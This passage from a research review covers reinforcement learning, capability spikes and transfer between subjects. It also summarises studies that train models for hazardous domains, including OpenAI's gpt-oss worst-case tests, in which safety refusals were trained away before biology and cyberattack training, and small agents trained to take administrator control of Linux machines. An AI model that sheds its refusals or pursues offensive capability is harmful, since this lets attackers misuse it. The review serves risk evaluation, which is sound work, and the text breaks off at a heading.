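In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the earlier training as well. Their models had only 100 million weights and learned from synthetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

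On problems of this familiar length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both at those lengths and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. There were no such gains when the practice problems were already familiar or far too hard.

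Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily. That could explain why base models catch up with the trained models, but not why they overtake them, which overtraining seems to explain better.

In another experiment, the models learned long problems in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only two-operation problems in a second kind. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, later reinforcement learning on both kinds did not transfer the skill to the second. At 1%, the skill transferred, even to problems with 20 operations. The 1% figure comes from one tiny model with a training set of 10 billion tokens, so it shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

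A developer can also fill gaps left by pretraining with mid-training, an intermediate stage of text prediction. Zhang and colleagues used problems near the limit of the model's ability for this stage. For the same amount of computation, mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A base model's failures may therefore be weak evidence about what it could learn after mid-training.

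### An experiment with two layers of skill

Claim 3 concerns what happens to the component skills while a model learns the harder task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. That counts against the claim, but Tsiokos (2026) gives a more complicated account in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*

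Tsiokos invented a game in which each round shows a board with four weights in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer is to forecast whether the next board will be low, neutral or high. A board's category depends only on the total in slot 1. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is on, the next board has a one-half chance of being high and a one-quarter chance each of being low or neutral. When it is off, the chances of high and low are reversed. Two identical boards can therefore require different forecasts, depending on the boards that came before.

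The networks had only about 40,000 weights and were trained only on the forecast. Tsiokos fitted probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal state. After training, a probe could read the slot 1 total on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37%. For the other four slots, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe's accuracy fell less, from about 60% to 38%, so the information had become harder to read but had not necessarily disappeared.

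The slot 1 total is a component of the forecast, and the other four totals are companions. Accuracy improved on the component but declined on the companions, which fits claim 2 much better than claim 3. An evaluator who used the simple probe's average accuracy over all five slots as a warning test would have seen it fall slightly, from about 30% to about 25%, even though the networks had learned to forecast well.

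Even the component was imperfect. The networks' average forecasting error was far below Tsiokos's limit, but on the worst constructed sequences their forecasts were about as wrong as if the switch were in the opposite position. In later runs, three networks misread 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards, mostly ones near the boundaries between low, neutral and high. A network with an excellent average forecast could therefore fail a component test made up of borderline boards. This is the experiment's best support for claim 3, but it depends on defining the threshold by average performance. None of these networks met Tsiokos's full criteria, which included the constructed sequences.

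Other runs showed that a network can have a skill without using it. Tsiokos trained some networks to output the totals as well as the forecast. On hundreds of boards, a network's totals put slot 1 in the right category, but its forecast fit a different category. Feeding the totals into the forecast reduced misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17.

Further training could also damage a component. Tsiokos started with a network that added up all 1,555 test sequences correctly and trained it on the forecast alone. After one update, it got 393, 5 and 518 right in three runs. Smaller updates did less damage, and continuing to train on the totals prevented nearly all of it. A model could therefore pass a component test before targeted training and fail it afterwards. This doesn't confirm claim 3, because the networks that lost the skill also failed the criteria for reliable forecasting.

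A small synthetic task can disprove a general rule, such as that learning a harder task always brings the whole layer of skills beneath it, but it can't show how often the rule fails in language models. Tsiokos's networks started with random weights and learned by prediction, without rewards. A language model has already used many of its component skills for other purposes, and may keep doing so during training. When Tsiokos changed the game so that the forecast could depend on any slot, probes could read all five totals on 88–95% of boards. The task was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that varied training would make the lower layer more even. Tsiokos, who also developed the theory behind the experiment, describes larger systems as "a test to run".

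### When training could carry a model past a threshold

These experiments make it plausible that reinforcement learning could carry a model past a threshold under four conditions:

- **A pass rate above zero.** The model has to succeed occasionally within the number of attempts that the developer can afford. Partial credit, imitation or mid-training can produce the first successes, so a base model that always fails is reassuring only if the developer can't use these methods.
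- **Known parts.** The model needs the component skills, although it may not yet be able to combine them.
- **A graded curriculum.** Practice problems should begin near the limit of what the model can do and lead towards the target. They also have to resemble the target in the right way, as the two sets of preparatory puzzles in DELTA showed.
- **Enough steps.** Progress may stay hidden for hundreds or thousands of updates, and training has to remain stable for that long.

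Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee success, and the experiments used fairly small models on tasks with automatic checks. But companion skills are not among the conditions, so these results are compatible with claim 2. They make claim 3 less likely, since a model that lacks a component will rarely produce the successes it needs to learn from. Evaluators can measure the base model's pass rate and component skills before training. To judge the other two conditions, they would need to know the developer's practice tasks and how long it plans to train.

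## Experiments that train on one subject and test on others

A model can cross a threshold in one ability without the skills that usually accompany it, but its training might improve those skills too. Researchers have looked for this transfer in two ways. In observational comparisons, they test both finished models that other people trained and the models those started from. In controlled experiments, they train copies of one model on one subject each and test every copy on several subjects. The controlled experiments are better evidence of how practice in one subject affects another, because finished models differ in their data, methods and starting points as well as their subjects.

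### Comparisons of finished models

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the models they started from. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and most had trained on mathematics or programming. The 16 tests covered those two subjects and some that depend more on knowledge, such as law, finance and medicine. On average, the trained models scored 2.9 points higher in the subjects they had trained on and 3.2 points lower in the others.

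The average gain disappears without two programming models from the Absolute Zero Reasoner family, and eight of the 18 models did worse even in their own subject. One of the two programming models started from a model with 7 billion weights that solved only 0.5% of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. A model less than half that size from the same series solved 67%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at Python, so it probably gave its answers in a format that the test software couldn't read. Training may have improved the format of its answers more than its programming.

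The losses in other subjects are more widespread. Twelve of the 18 models scored lower outside their own subjects, and the average loss is still 3.7 points after excluding the same two models.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Most did not carry their gains over to other subjects. Gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions. Huan and colleagues measured this by dividing each model's relative improvement on other tests by its relative improvement in mathematics. This ratio can mislead because a small gain in mathematics makes it large. One model from their later experiment got a ratio of 742% on other reasoning tests, although its mathematics had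 improved little and its programming had got worse.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 32 billion weights each. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained mainly on mathematics, and Cheng and colleagues trained Guru on six subjects. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, against 34.9% for Guru, but only 0.5% on zebra puzzles, against 45.2%. These puzzles ask the solver to fill in a grid of facts about several people from a list of clues. Open-Reasoner-Zero's profile looks very jagged probably because the model failed to write a grid that the software could read. The puzzle test gives partial credit, so even a randomly filled grid should usually earn more than 0.5%. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, the two models were much closer, at 84% and 91%.

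### Training on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment is the best evidence here for broad transfer. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B with GRPO on mathematics problems only. Its average on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its score also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

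Across four reasoning tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 30.2% to 51.0%. (The paper prints 60.0%, which doesn't match its four individual scores.) About two-thirds of this gain came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics raised that score slightly further, so the base model may simply have had trouble putting its answers in the required format. Without the planning test, the average gain is 9.5 points, much less than the 26 points gained in mathematics but still substantial for subjects the model never practised.

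Hu and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. After GRPO on 40,000 mathematics problems, the model gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 points across programming and the knowledge-heavy subjects. The loss came from the knowledge-heavy tests, because programming improved, including a rise from 17.5% to 20.3% on LiveCodeBench.

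Scores on most of those tests hardly changed, however. Law stayed level and one medical test rose by two points, while finance fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Finance also fell in Hu and colleagues' other single-subject runs, by 4.8 points after programming practice and by 10.6 after practice on knowledge-heavy questions. If the finance score falls whatever the model practises, we can infer little from the fall about mathematics in particular.

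The overall loss also depended on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with a Llama model of 3 billion weights, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. Both gains were statistically significant, an exception to the paper's broad conclusion that gains don't carry over to unfamiliar subjects. The gap between the trained subject and the rest was more consistent, at about five points in both runs and in a third that used DAPO instead of GRPO. The gap also widened with more training. In a longer run, the small model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere after 100 steps, and had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5 after 1,200.

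Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether size makes a difference. They trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that a model's error rate L falls with the amount of training data D roughly as

log L = −k(N) log D + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N),

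where N is the model's size and k(N) is how efficiently it learns. E(N) depends on size too, while K and N₀ are constants. With one set of their fitted values (K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion), doubling the data removes about 3% of the remaining errors for a model with 7 billion weights and about 9% for one with 72 billion. Larger models therefore get more mathematics out of the same practice.

Training on mathematics left scores in science and programming almost flat at every model size, and scores on zebra puzzles fell in the larger models, most clearly in those with 14 billion weights. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive practice in mathematics interferes with other kinds of reasoning. They plot these results without giving the numbers, and the science and puzzle tests had only 200 questions each, so readers could miss small effects.

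### Training on programming and puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles in separate runs. They used both the base model and an "instruct" version, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems raised the base model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 56.4% to 76.0%. Its average on two kinds of puzzle rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%.

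The individual scores behind both averages changed unevenly. In programming, the MBPP score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%, while the HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%. Both tests require short Python programs, so training on mathematics can't simply have made the model worse at Python. Li and colleagues included worked examples in the MBPP prompts but not in the HumanEval prompts, which might explain part of the difference.

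The puzzle gain is partly suspect too. The base model's score on zebra puzzles rose from 0.3% to 21.5%, but the instruct version scored 31.5% before the mathematics training and slightly less after it. Training the base model on programming alone raised its zebra score to 31.2%, so mathematics had no special effect. Almost any practice seems to have taught the base model to give a usable answer. In the other kind of puzzle, knights and knaves, the solver works out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Scores on it rose from 17.9% to 26.7% in the base model and from 10.1% to 25.0% in the instruct version. This is better evidence of transfer because it doesn't depend on a starting score near zero.

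Transfer also ran the other way, from puzzles to mathematics. After practising only knights and knaves, the base model scored 68.4% on MATH500, a gain more than half as large as the one from practising mathematics. The instruct version rose from 69.0% to 73.2%, slightly above the 72.6% it reached after mathematics practice. Its Countdown score also rose, from 24.4% to 34.0%, but practice on a different set of logic puzzles cut the Countdown score to 2.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the fixed format of those puzzles made the model too rigid.

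The same knights-and-knaves run produced the sharpest capability spike in these studies. The instruct version's score on the trained puzzle rose from 10.1% to 99.1%, while its score on zebra puzzles fell from 31.5% to 17.9%. People solve both kinds of puzzle by keeping track of what each clue rules out, so we would expect someone who got nearly every knights-and-knaves question right to do fairly well on zebra puzzles. Zebra puzzles would have been a poor warning test for this model because its score on them fell as its score on the trained puzzle rose.

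Training on programming lowered the base model's MATH500 score by 5.6 points but raised the instruct model's by 3.0. Li and colleagues found that the base model had learned rigid formatting from the code, which made its answers to other questions hard to extract.

### Six subjects compared

Cheng and colleagues covered more subjects than the other studies. Their training set, Guru, has 92,000 examples in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. Simulation here means working out a program's output or input without running it. For their transfer experiment, they took 3,000 examples from each subject and trained separate copies of the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5.

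The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained on other subjects, but it mostly improved at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on them directly. In the subjects that benefited from training on others, scores rose more on easy tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval than on hard ones such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. The pattern was much the same for both model sizes.

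The way Cheng and colleagues selected a version of the model from each run may make transfer look better than it was. They tested the model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average over all 13 tests. If scores in other subjects rise early and fall later, this procedure tends to pick a version from before the fall, whereas a developer interested only in mathematics would continue training past that point.

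### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

How a model learns a subject seems to affect its other skills as much as which subject it learns. Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning, using correct solutions written by a larger model. Its mathematics average reached 49.8%, close to the 53.8% from reinforcement learning. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. After reinforcement learning, the instruction-following score was almost unchanged at 70.0%.

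Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy learning, in which the model learns from text it has just written. Its updates then mostly adjust how often it does things it already does. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to match another writer's text word by word, which can displace its existing behavior. As evidence, they show that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words less than supervised fine-tuning did on every kind of task they measured.

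Their evidence from inside the model is weaker. They measured how far its internal representations moved during training. On mathematics questions, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after supervised fine-tuning. On everyday tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2 respectively, but the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. The small difference in shift can't explain the large gap in scores.

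The experiment doesn't isolate on-policy learning either, because reinforcement learning also uses the model's failures, while supervised fine-tuning used only correct solutions. A cleaner test would fine-tune the model on its own correct solutions. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with invented functions, this still worked much worse than reinforcement learning, although they weren't measuring transfer between subjects. Still, the difference is large enough to matter in practice, because developers often use both methods, and a stage of supervised fine-tuning on one subject could lower companion skills that reinforcement learning would have left unchanged.

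### The results side by side

The table gives changes in percentage points from each starting model. Where a study reports no suitable average, the figure is for the named test. For Li and colleagues, the first figure is for the base model and the second for the instruct version.

| Trained on | Tested on | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Programming | Huan and colleagues: +10.9 (LiveCodeBench); Hu and colleagues: +2.8 (LiveCodeBench); Li and colleagues: −6.9, −7.0; Tan and colleagues: about 0 |
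| Mathematics | Science | Huan and colleagues: +15.1 (GPQA Diamond); Tan and colleagues: about 0 |
| Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Li and colleagues: +15.0, +6.5; Tan and colleagues: down in larger models |
| Mathematics | Finance | Hu and colleagues: −7.3 |
| Programming | Mathematics | Li and colleagues: −5.6, +3.0 (MATH500); Hu and colleagues: +0.5 (MATH500) |
| Programming | Knights and knaves | Li and colleagues: −4.0, +7.4 |
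| Knights and knaves | Mathematics | Li and colleagues: +12.0, +4.2 (MATH500) |
| Knights and knaves | Programming | Li and colleagues: −11.4, −4.3 |
| Knowledge-heavy subjects | Mathematics | Hu and colleagues: +1.4 |
| Knowledge-heavy subjects | Programming | Hu and colleagues: about 0 |
| Any other subject | Mathematics, programming, science | Cheng and colleagues: up, especially on easier tests |
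| Any other subject | Logic, simulation, tables | Cheng and colleagues: little or no gain |

Mathematics to programming is the best-studied pair, and the four studies that give a separate result for it don't agree even on its sign.

### Why the studies disagree

Answer format probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues tested this by giving one trained model the same questions under three prompt templates, the standard wording that surrounds each question. The model, a base version trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, scored 3.0% on the programming benchmark MBPP with one template, 51.8% with another and 64.4% with the third. Before training it had scored 64.8%. Puzzle training therefore seems to have lowered the score by 13 points with the second template but only 0.4 with the third.

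Format can also make transfer look larger than it is. A base model that has never learned to mark its final answer will gain on every test once any training teaches it to. Starting from an instruct version removes some of this effect, and the gain on puzzles from mathematics training was then 6.5 points instead of 15.0. Format doesn't explain every effect, though, since the instruct version's zebra score fell from 31.5% to below 22% with all three templates after knights-and-knaves training.

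The difficulty of the training problems may explain much of the conflict over programming. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on a broad set of mathematics problems and another on a set with most of the easy ones removed. The model trained on the harder set scored higher on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%). Li and colleagues trained on a random sample of problems and saw HumanEval rise to about 82%, close to the score of Cheng and colleagues' broad-set model. Tan and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' filtered set and saw no improvement. The three studies differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a developer who picks hard problems to reach a demanding threshold would get less improvement in other subjects, at least on easy tests.

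Cheng and colleagues emphasise pretraining. The base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so in their view almost any practice in reasoning can bring out what it learned then. It has seen fewer logic grids and has to learn to solve them from the practice itself. This fits their results, but they didn't measure how much of each subject was in the pretraining data. The less familiar subjects also included tests with some of the lowest starting scores, and a model that fails nearly every question can improve somewhat without getting any more of them right. Their experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of an unfamiliar subject from the effect of a hard test.

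Hu and colleagues look instead at how similar the subjects are. They had one language model solve 1,470 test problems and another label each step of its reasoning, for instance as planning, calculation or checking. They then used the Jeffreys divergence to compare how often each kind of step occurred in different subjects. The divergence between two subjects is the sum of (p − q) ln(p/q) over all kinds of step, where p and q are the shares of reasoning steps of that kind in each subject. It is zero when the shares are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-heavy subjects, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge-heavy subjects.

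These distances fit the gains from mathematics to programming in Hu and colleagues' experiment. But the formula gives the same distance in both directions, while transfer often differs by direction. For example, practice in knowledge-heavy subjects helped mathematics, but mathematics practice didn't help those subjects. Two subjects can also share a pattern of steps that require different skills. A calculation step could be long division or tracing a loop in a program.

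Larger models didn't reliably transfer more in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues saw similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion weights, and Tan and colleagues found that nothing outside mathematics improved much with scale. Hu and colleagues argue that larger models overfit to their subject, but several of the pairs they compare differ in more than size. For example, one of their finance models started from Llama and its larger counterpart from Qwen3. Huan and colleagues' strong result came from a newer base model with only 14 billion weights, which suggests that earlier training matters more than size within this range.

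### From small experiments to frontier training

The knights-and-knaves run is enough to disprove the idea that a large gain in one subject always improves related skills. It supports claim 1, that one domain can improve much faster than the rest, and it nearly supports claim 2, but nobody had set a threshold beforehand. The experiments also show that the gap can grow with more training, so a developer's warning test might become less informative during a run.

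These experiments can't show how large such gaps would be in a leading commercial model. The models tested had at most 72 billion weights and trained mainly on short questions that they answered in one go. They had little chance to practise using tools or recovering from a mistake over dozens of steps, so the experiments only weakly test the bet on general skills that Patel describes. A leading model has also had much more training in following instructions, which should remove many of the formatting failures that distort these results in both directions.

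A more basic difficulty is that developers train on thousands of environments at once, and the effects of single subjects don't add up. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training the base model on mathematics lowered its programming average by 3.2 points, and training it on puzzles raised that average by 3.9, but training it on both lowered it by 22.6. Adding programming problems prevented this drop and gave the best overall average of any combination, 56.6% compared with 31.5% before training. The puzzle average, though, was 49.7%, compared with 62.0% after training on puzzles alone.

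Cheng and colleagues' results are more favourable to mixtures. Their model trained on all six subjects matched or beat the single-subject models on most tests, including in those models' own subjects. Hu and colleagues' mixture did less well. Their small model lost 3.6 points in mathematics even though a third of its practice problems were mathematical.

Every subject in these mixtures came with its own problems to train on, so a good score in one of them is mostly evidence that direct practice works. Xiaomi's report of wider gains after training on code is closer to frontier training, but it doesn't show how the model would have scored on a subject left out of training. To find out, a developer could leave one group of environments out of a large mixture, train as usual, and compare the model's scores in that group with those of a model trained on the full mixture.

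## Experiments that aim training at a hazardous domain

A more direct test is to train a model for a dangerous ability and measure how capable it becomes. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and train further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training one copy of the model for biology and another for breaking into computer systems.

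The researchers used the larger version of gpt-oss, which has 117 billion weights, and OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training data and perhaps a seven-figure computing budget, who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Because gpt-oss had already had extensive general reinforcement learning, they expected improvements in the targeted areas rather than in all areas.

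The researchers wanted to know whether training could bring the model to "High", a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

### Training for biology

The released gpt-oss model refuses many dangerous requests, so Wallace and colleagues first rewarded it for complying, which reduced refusals almost to zero. For the biology copy, they combined this reward with practice in web browsing and several collections of biology questions. Early tests showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they built practice tasks in which OpenAI's o3 model inserted errors into protocols from the internet and gpt-oss had to find them.

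The table compares the trained model with human experts. The expert scores come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two |
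| Errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | below |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

The increase in the first row looks large because the released model refused to answer that test's questions and so scored about zero. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing.

The trained model beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge test and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model. On most of the study's own tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored nearly as well as the version of gpt-oss without this training. Wallace and colleagues didn't train those models for biology, so the comparison probably understates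 what an attacker could already do with them.

### Training for cyberattacks

The other copy practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mainly from high-school and university competitions. In each challenge, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, security tools and a web browser, but it could not open sites that contained solutions.

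Wallace and colleagues held back the professional-level challenges for testing. On these, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored three points below o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a sequence of different steps. Every model scored zero without help. The study and the model card give conflicting accounts of whether any model succeeded with hints.

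Other methods did little better. Imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, or having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next commands, added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They adapted the pass@k formula by raising k to a power, α, to allow for repeated attempts that fail in the same way. That many attempts might be practical against a private copy of some software but would be hard to hide on a live system.

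### What limited each model

Browsing and the removal of refusals, the two main sources of improvement in biology, were of little use for cyberattacks. gpt-oss had never refused the security tests. Even after training with the browser, it didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful by browsing in only 4%.

The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools, made poor use of hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Any long computer task requires the component skills it was missing. gpt-oss had already practised these skills extensively, so a few hundred more challenges were unlikely to fix the problem. This fits the earlier prediction that a model needs fairly reliable component skills before targeted training can help much.

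In biology, the model's remaining weakness was finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues had built practice tasks specifically for this skill, but the model still fell short of experts. This counts against the idea that a developer can readily produce a capability spike in a chosen skill. However, it is only one attempt, and errors inserted by another model may be poor practice for finding the mistakes people make in laboratories.

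OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither copy reached High. For biology, OpenAI cites the protocol results and the model's inability to read images, which limits its use in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, the trained model failed on the networks and was no better than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. Wallace and colleagues treat those failures as strong evidence that the model lacked skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, but they say success would not have proved that it had reached High.

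OpenAI was evaluating its own model before releasing it, but it asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The study doesn't report how either copy scored outside the domain it was trained on, so it can't show whether other abilities lagged.

### Security agents trained on practice challenges

Academic researchers have trained much smaller models for security work, with larger gains. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used GRPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They wrote a program that generates endless variations on 50 kinds of code-breaking puzzle, and trained the model only on the easy ones. On harder puzzles, it rarely succeeded and learned to earn only the partial rewards for correct formatting and working code.

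After training, the model solved 88–90% of new easy puzzles at least once in eight attempts. The paper gives both 35% and 10% as the starting score, but 35% is probably the fairer one to use because 10% matches the untrained model's score on puzzles of all difficulties. The trained model was still unreliable, succeeding in most of its eight attempts on only 14–24% of the puzzles.

Its gains outside these puzzles were small and uneven. On a general set of capture-the-flag challenges, two of the three training methods raised the score to 18%, and the third left it at 8%. The paper implies two different starting scores, 7% and 10%. Most of the challenges included files that the model couldn't handle well, which left little room for improvement.

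On multiple-choice questions about cryptography, one method raised the score from 4% to 19% and the others made almost no difference. But each question offered four to eight answers. If only one is correct, random guessing would find it within eight tries on about 66% of questions or more. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so this test is a poor measure of its knowledge of cryptography.

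In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights to gain full administrator control of a Linux computer, starting from an ordinary account. The model first imitated 2,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model, and then practised by reinforcement learning. The test had 12 scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

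| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 40.8% |
| After imitation | 79.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

The training cost about $121. In an earlier study of the same scenarios, a professional security tester with seven years' experience succeeded in about 75% of them, although the time limits and tools were different.

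Ten of the scenarios used the kinds of weakness the model had practised, with details such as passwords and file locations changed. The trained model solved all of these every time, along with an eleventh that the untrained model could already solve. The twelfth used a kind of weakness that Normann and colleagues had left out of training, and the trained model succeeded in two of ten attempts. It recognised the weakness in every failed attempt but couldn't finish the attack. Google's Gemma 4, a model nearly eight times as large, succeeded in all ten attempts without any special training.

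This result comes closer to claim 2 than the gpt-oss study does, because a small model did better overall than the professional while remaining poor at a closely related skill. But nobody had set the professional's score as a threshold. Normann and colleagues also tested only this one task, so the result can't show what happened to the model's wider abilities.

More practice also seemed to narrow what the model had learned. With the reward that Normann and colleagues chose, success on unfamiliar versions of the practice tasks peaked at 90% after 300 steps and fell to 87% by step 1,000, while success in training stayed high. With a different reward, which gave a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, success on the unfamiliar versions fell from 90% to 75%. By then the model often tried familiar attacks before checking whether the computer had the weakness they needed.

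Other projects have trained different parts of the job:

- **Imitation.** *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports gains of up to 9.9% over strong baselines after models imitated just 486 successful attempts.
- **Penetration testing.** *Pentest-R1* (2025) combines training on expert data with live practice, and claims performance that rivals or beats leading commercial models.
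- **Strategy.** *Mastermind* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that improves the choice of strategy for reproducing known software flaws, without changing the model that carries it out.
- **Defence.** *Minerva* (2026) describes training on checkable tasks in analysing security threats, which raised average scores on 12 tests. It warns that such training may also improve a model's results on tests related to attacks.

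Experiments that aim training at a hazardous domain are still uncommon. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) cites a survey of more than 160 papers on AI security agents, only eight of which used reinforcement learning or training on preferences.

### How much the gpt-oss result proves

A larger computing budget alone probably wouldn't have changed the result. The study assumed an attacker with far more to spend than Normann and colleagues' $121. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, improved a model's score on high-school security challenges by more than 40% in relative terms with eight hours on one high-end processor. Their methods included training the model on its own successes and allowing it more attempts. Wallace and colleagues' tests already allowed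 12 attempts at each challenge, so they had less to gain from adding more.

The choice of practice tasks is a more serious limitation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was small and incomplete. It covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Its 264 challenges are also far fewer than the 5,000 puzzles that Muzsai and colleagues generated or the 7,249 bug-fixing tasks described earlier. The model practised on individual challenges, but the hardest test used whole networks. Its failure on that test shows that the practice didn't transfer, but leaves open what practice on networks would have achieved.

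A score of zero doesn't rule out such practice either. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. A model that completes a network 2% of the time would fail all 30 trials about 55% of the time, yet 2% is roughly the pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees considered enough for training. OpenAI also had versions of the networks with hints or part of the solution. A determined attacker could build similar versions and train a model on them before moving to the full networks.

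Wei and colleagues explain that security may suit this kind of practice because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, and can often copy the target and start over. Starting over is harder on a live system that keeps track of earlier attempts, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords. But an attacker can train on copies and save the live system for the final attempt.

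It is less clear what further training could achieve in biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues say that restoring it might help more than reinforcement learning did. They also found some evidence against a quick gain, since gpt-oss scored about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further training may recover abilities that filtering was meant to remove from models of biological sequences. Those models work very differently from gpt-oss, so the finding may not apply to it.

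The strength of the starting model probably matters most. If poor time management and clumsy tool use limited gpt-oss, training on the same 264 challenges might improve a model without those weaknesses much more. Open-weight models have since improved, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved nearly all of Normann and colleagues' scenarios with no special training. Those scenarios are easier than attacking a network, but a result from August 2025 offers little reassurance about these newer models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

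A search of research papers found no 2026 study that repeats the gpt-oss experiment on a stronger open-weight model. Developers or government institutes may have run one and published the results elsewhere or kept them private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says this kind of test is necessary before any open-weight release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model could do.

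## Systems built for one domain that outperform experts

OpenAI's researchers started with a broadly capable model, and targeted training added little. Other developers have achieved much more with systems that can do almost nothing outside one domain. Most of them chose problems where a computer can check every answer exactly and attempts are easy to repeat, so their results show what training can achieve under nearly ideal conditions.

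### Turning a problem into a game

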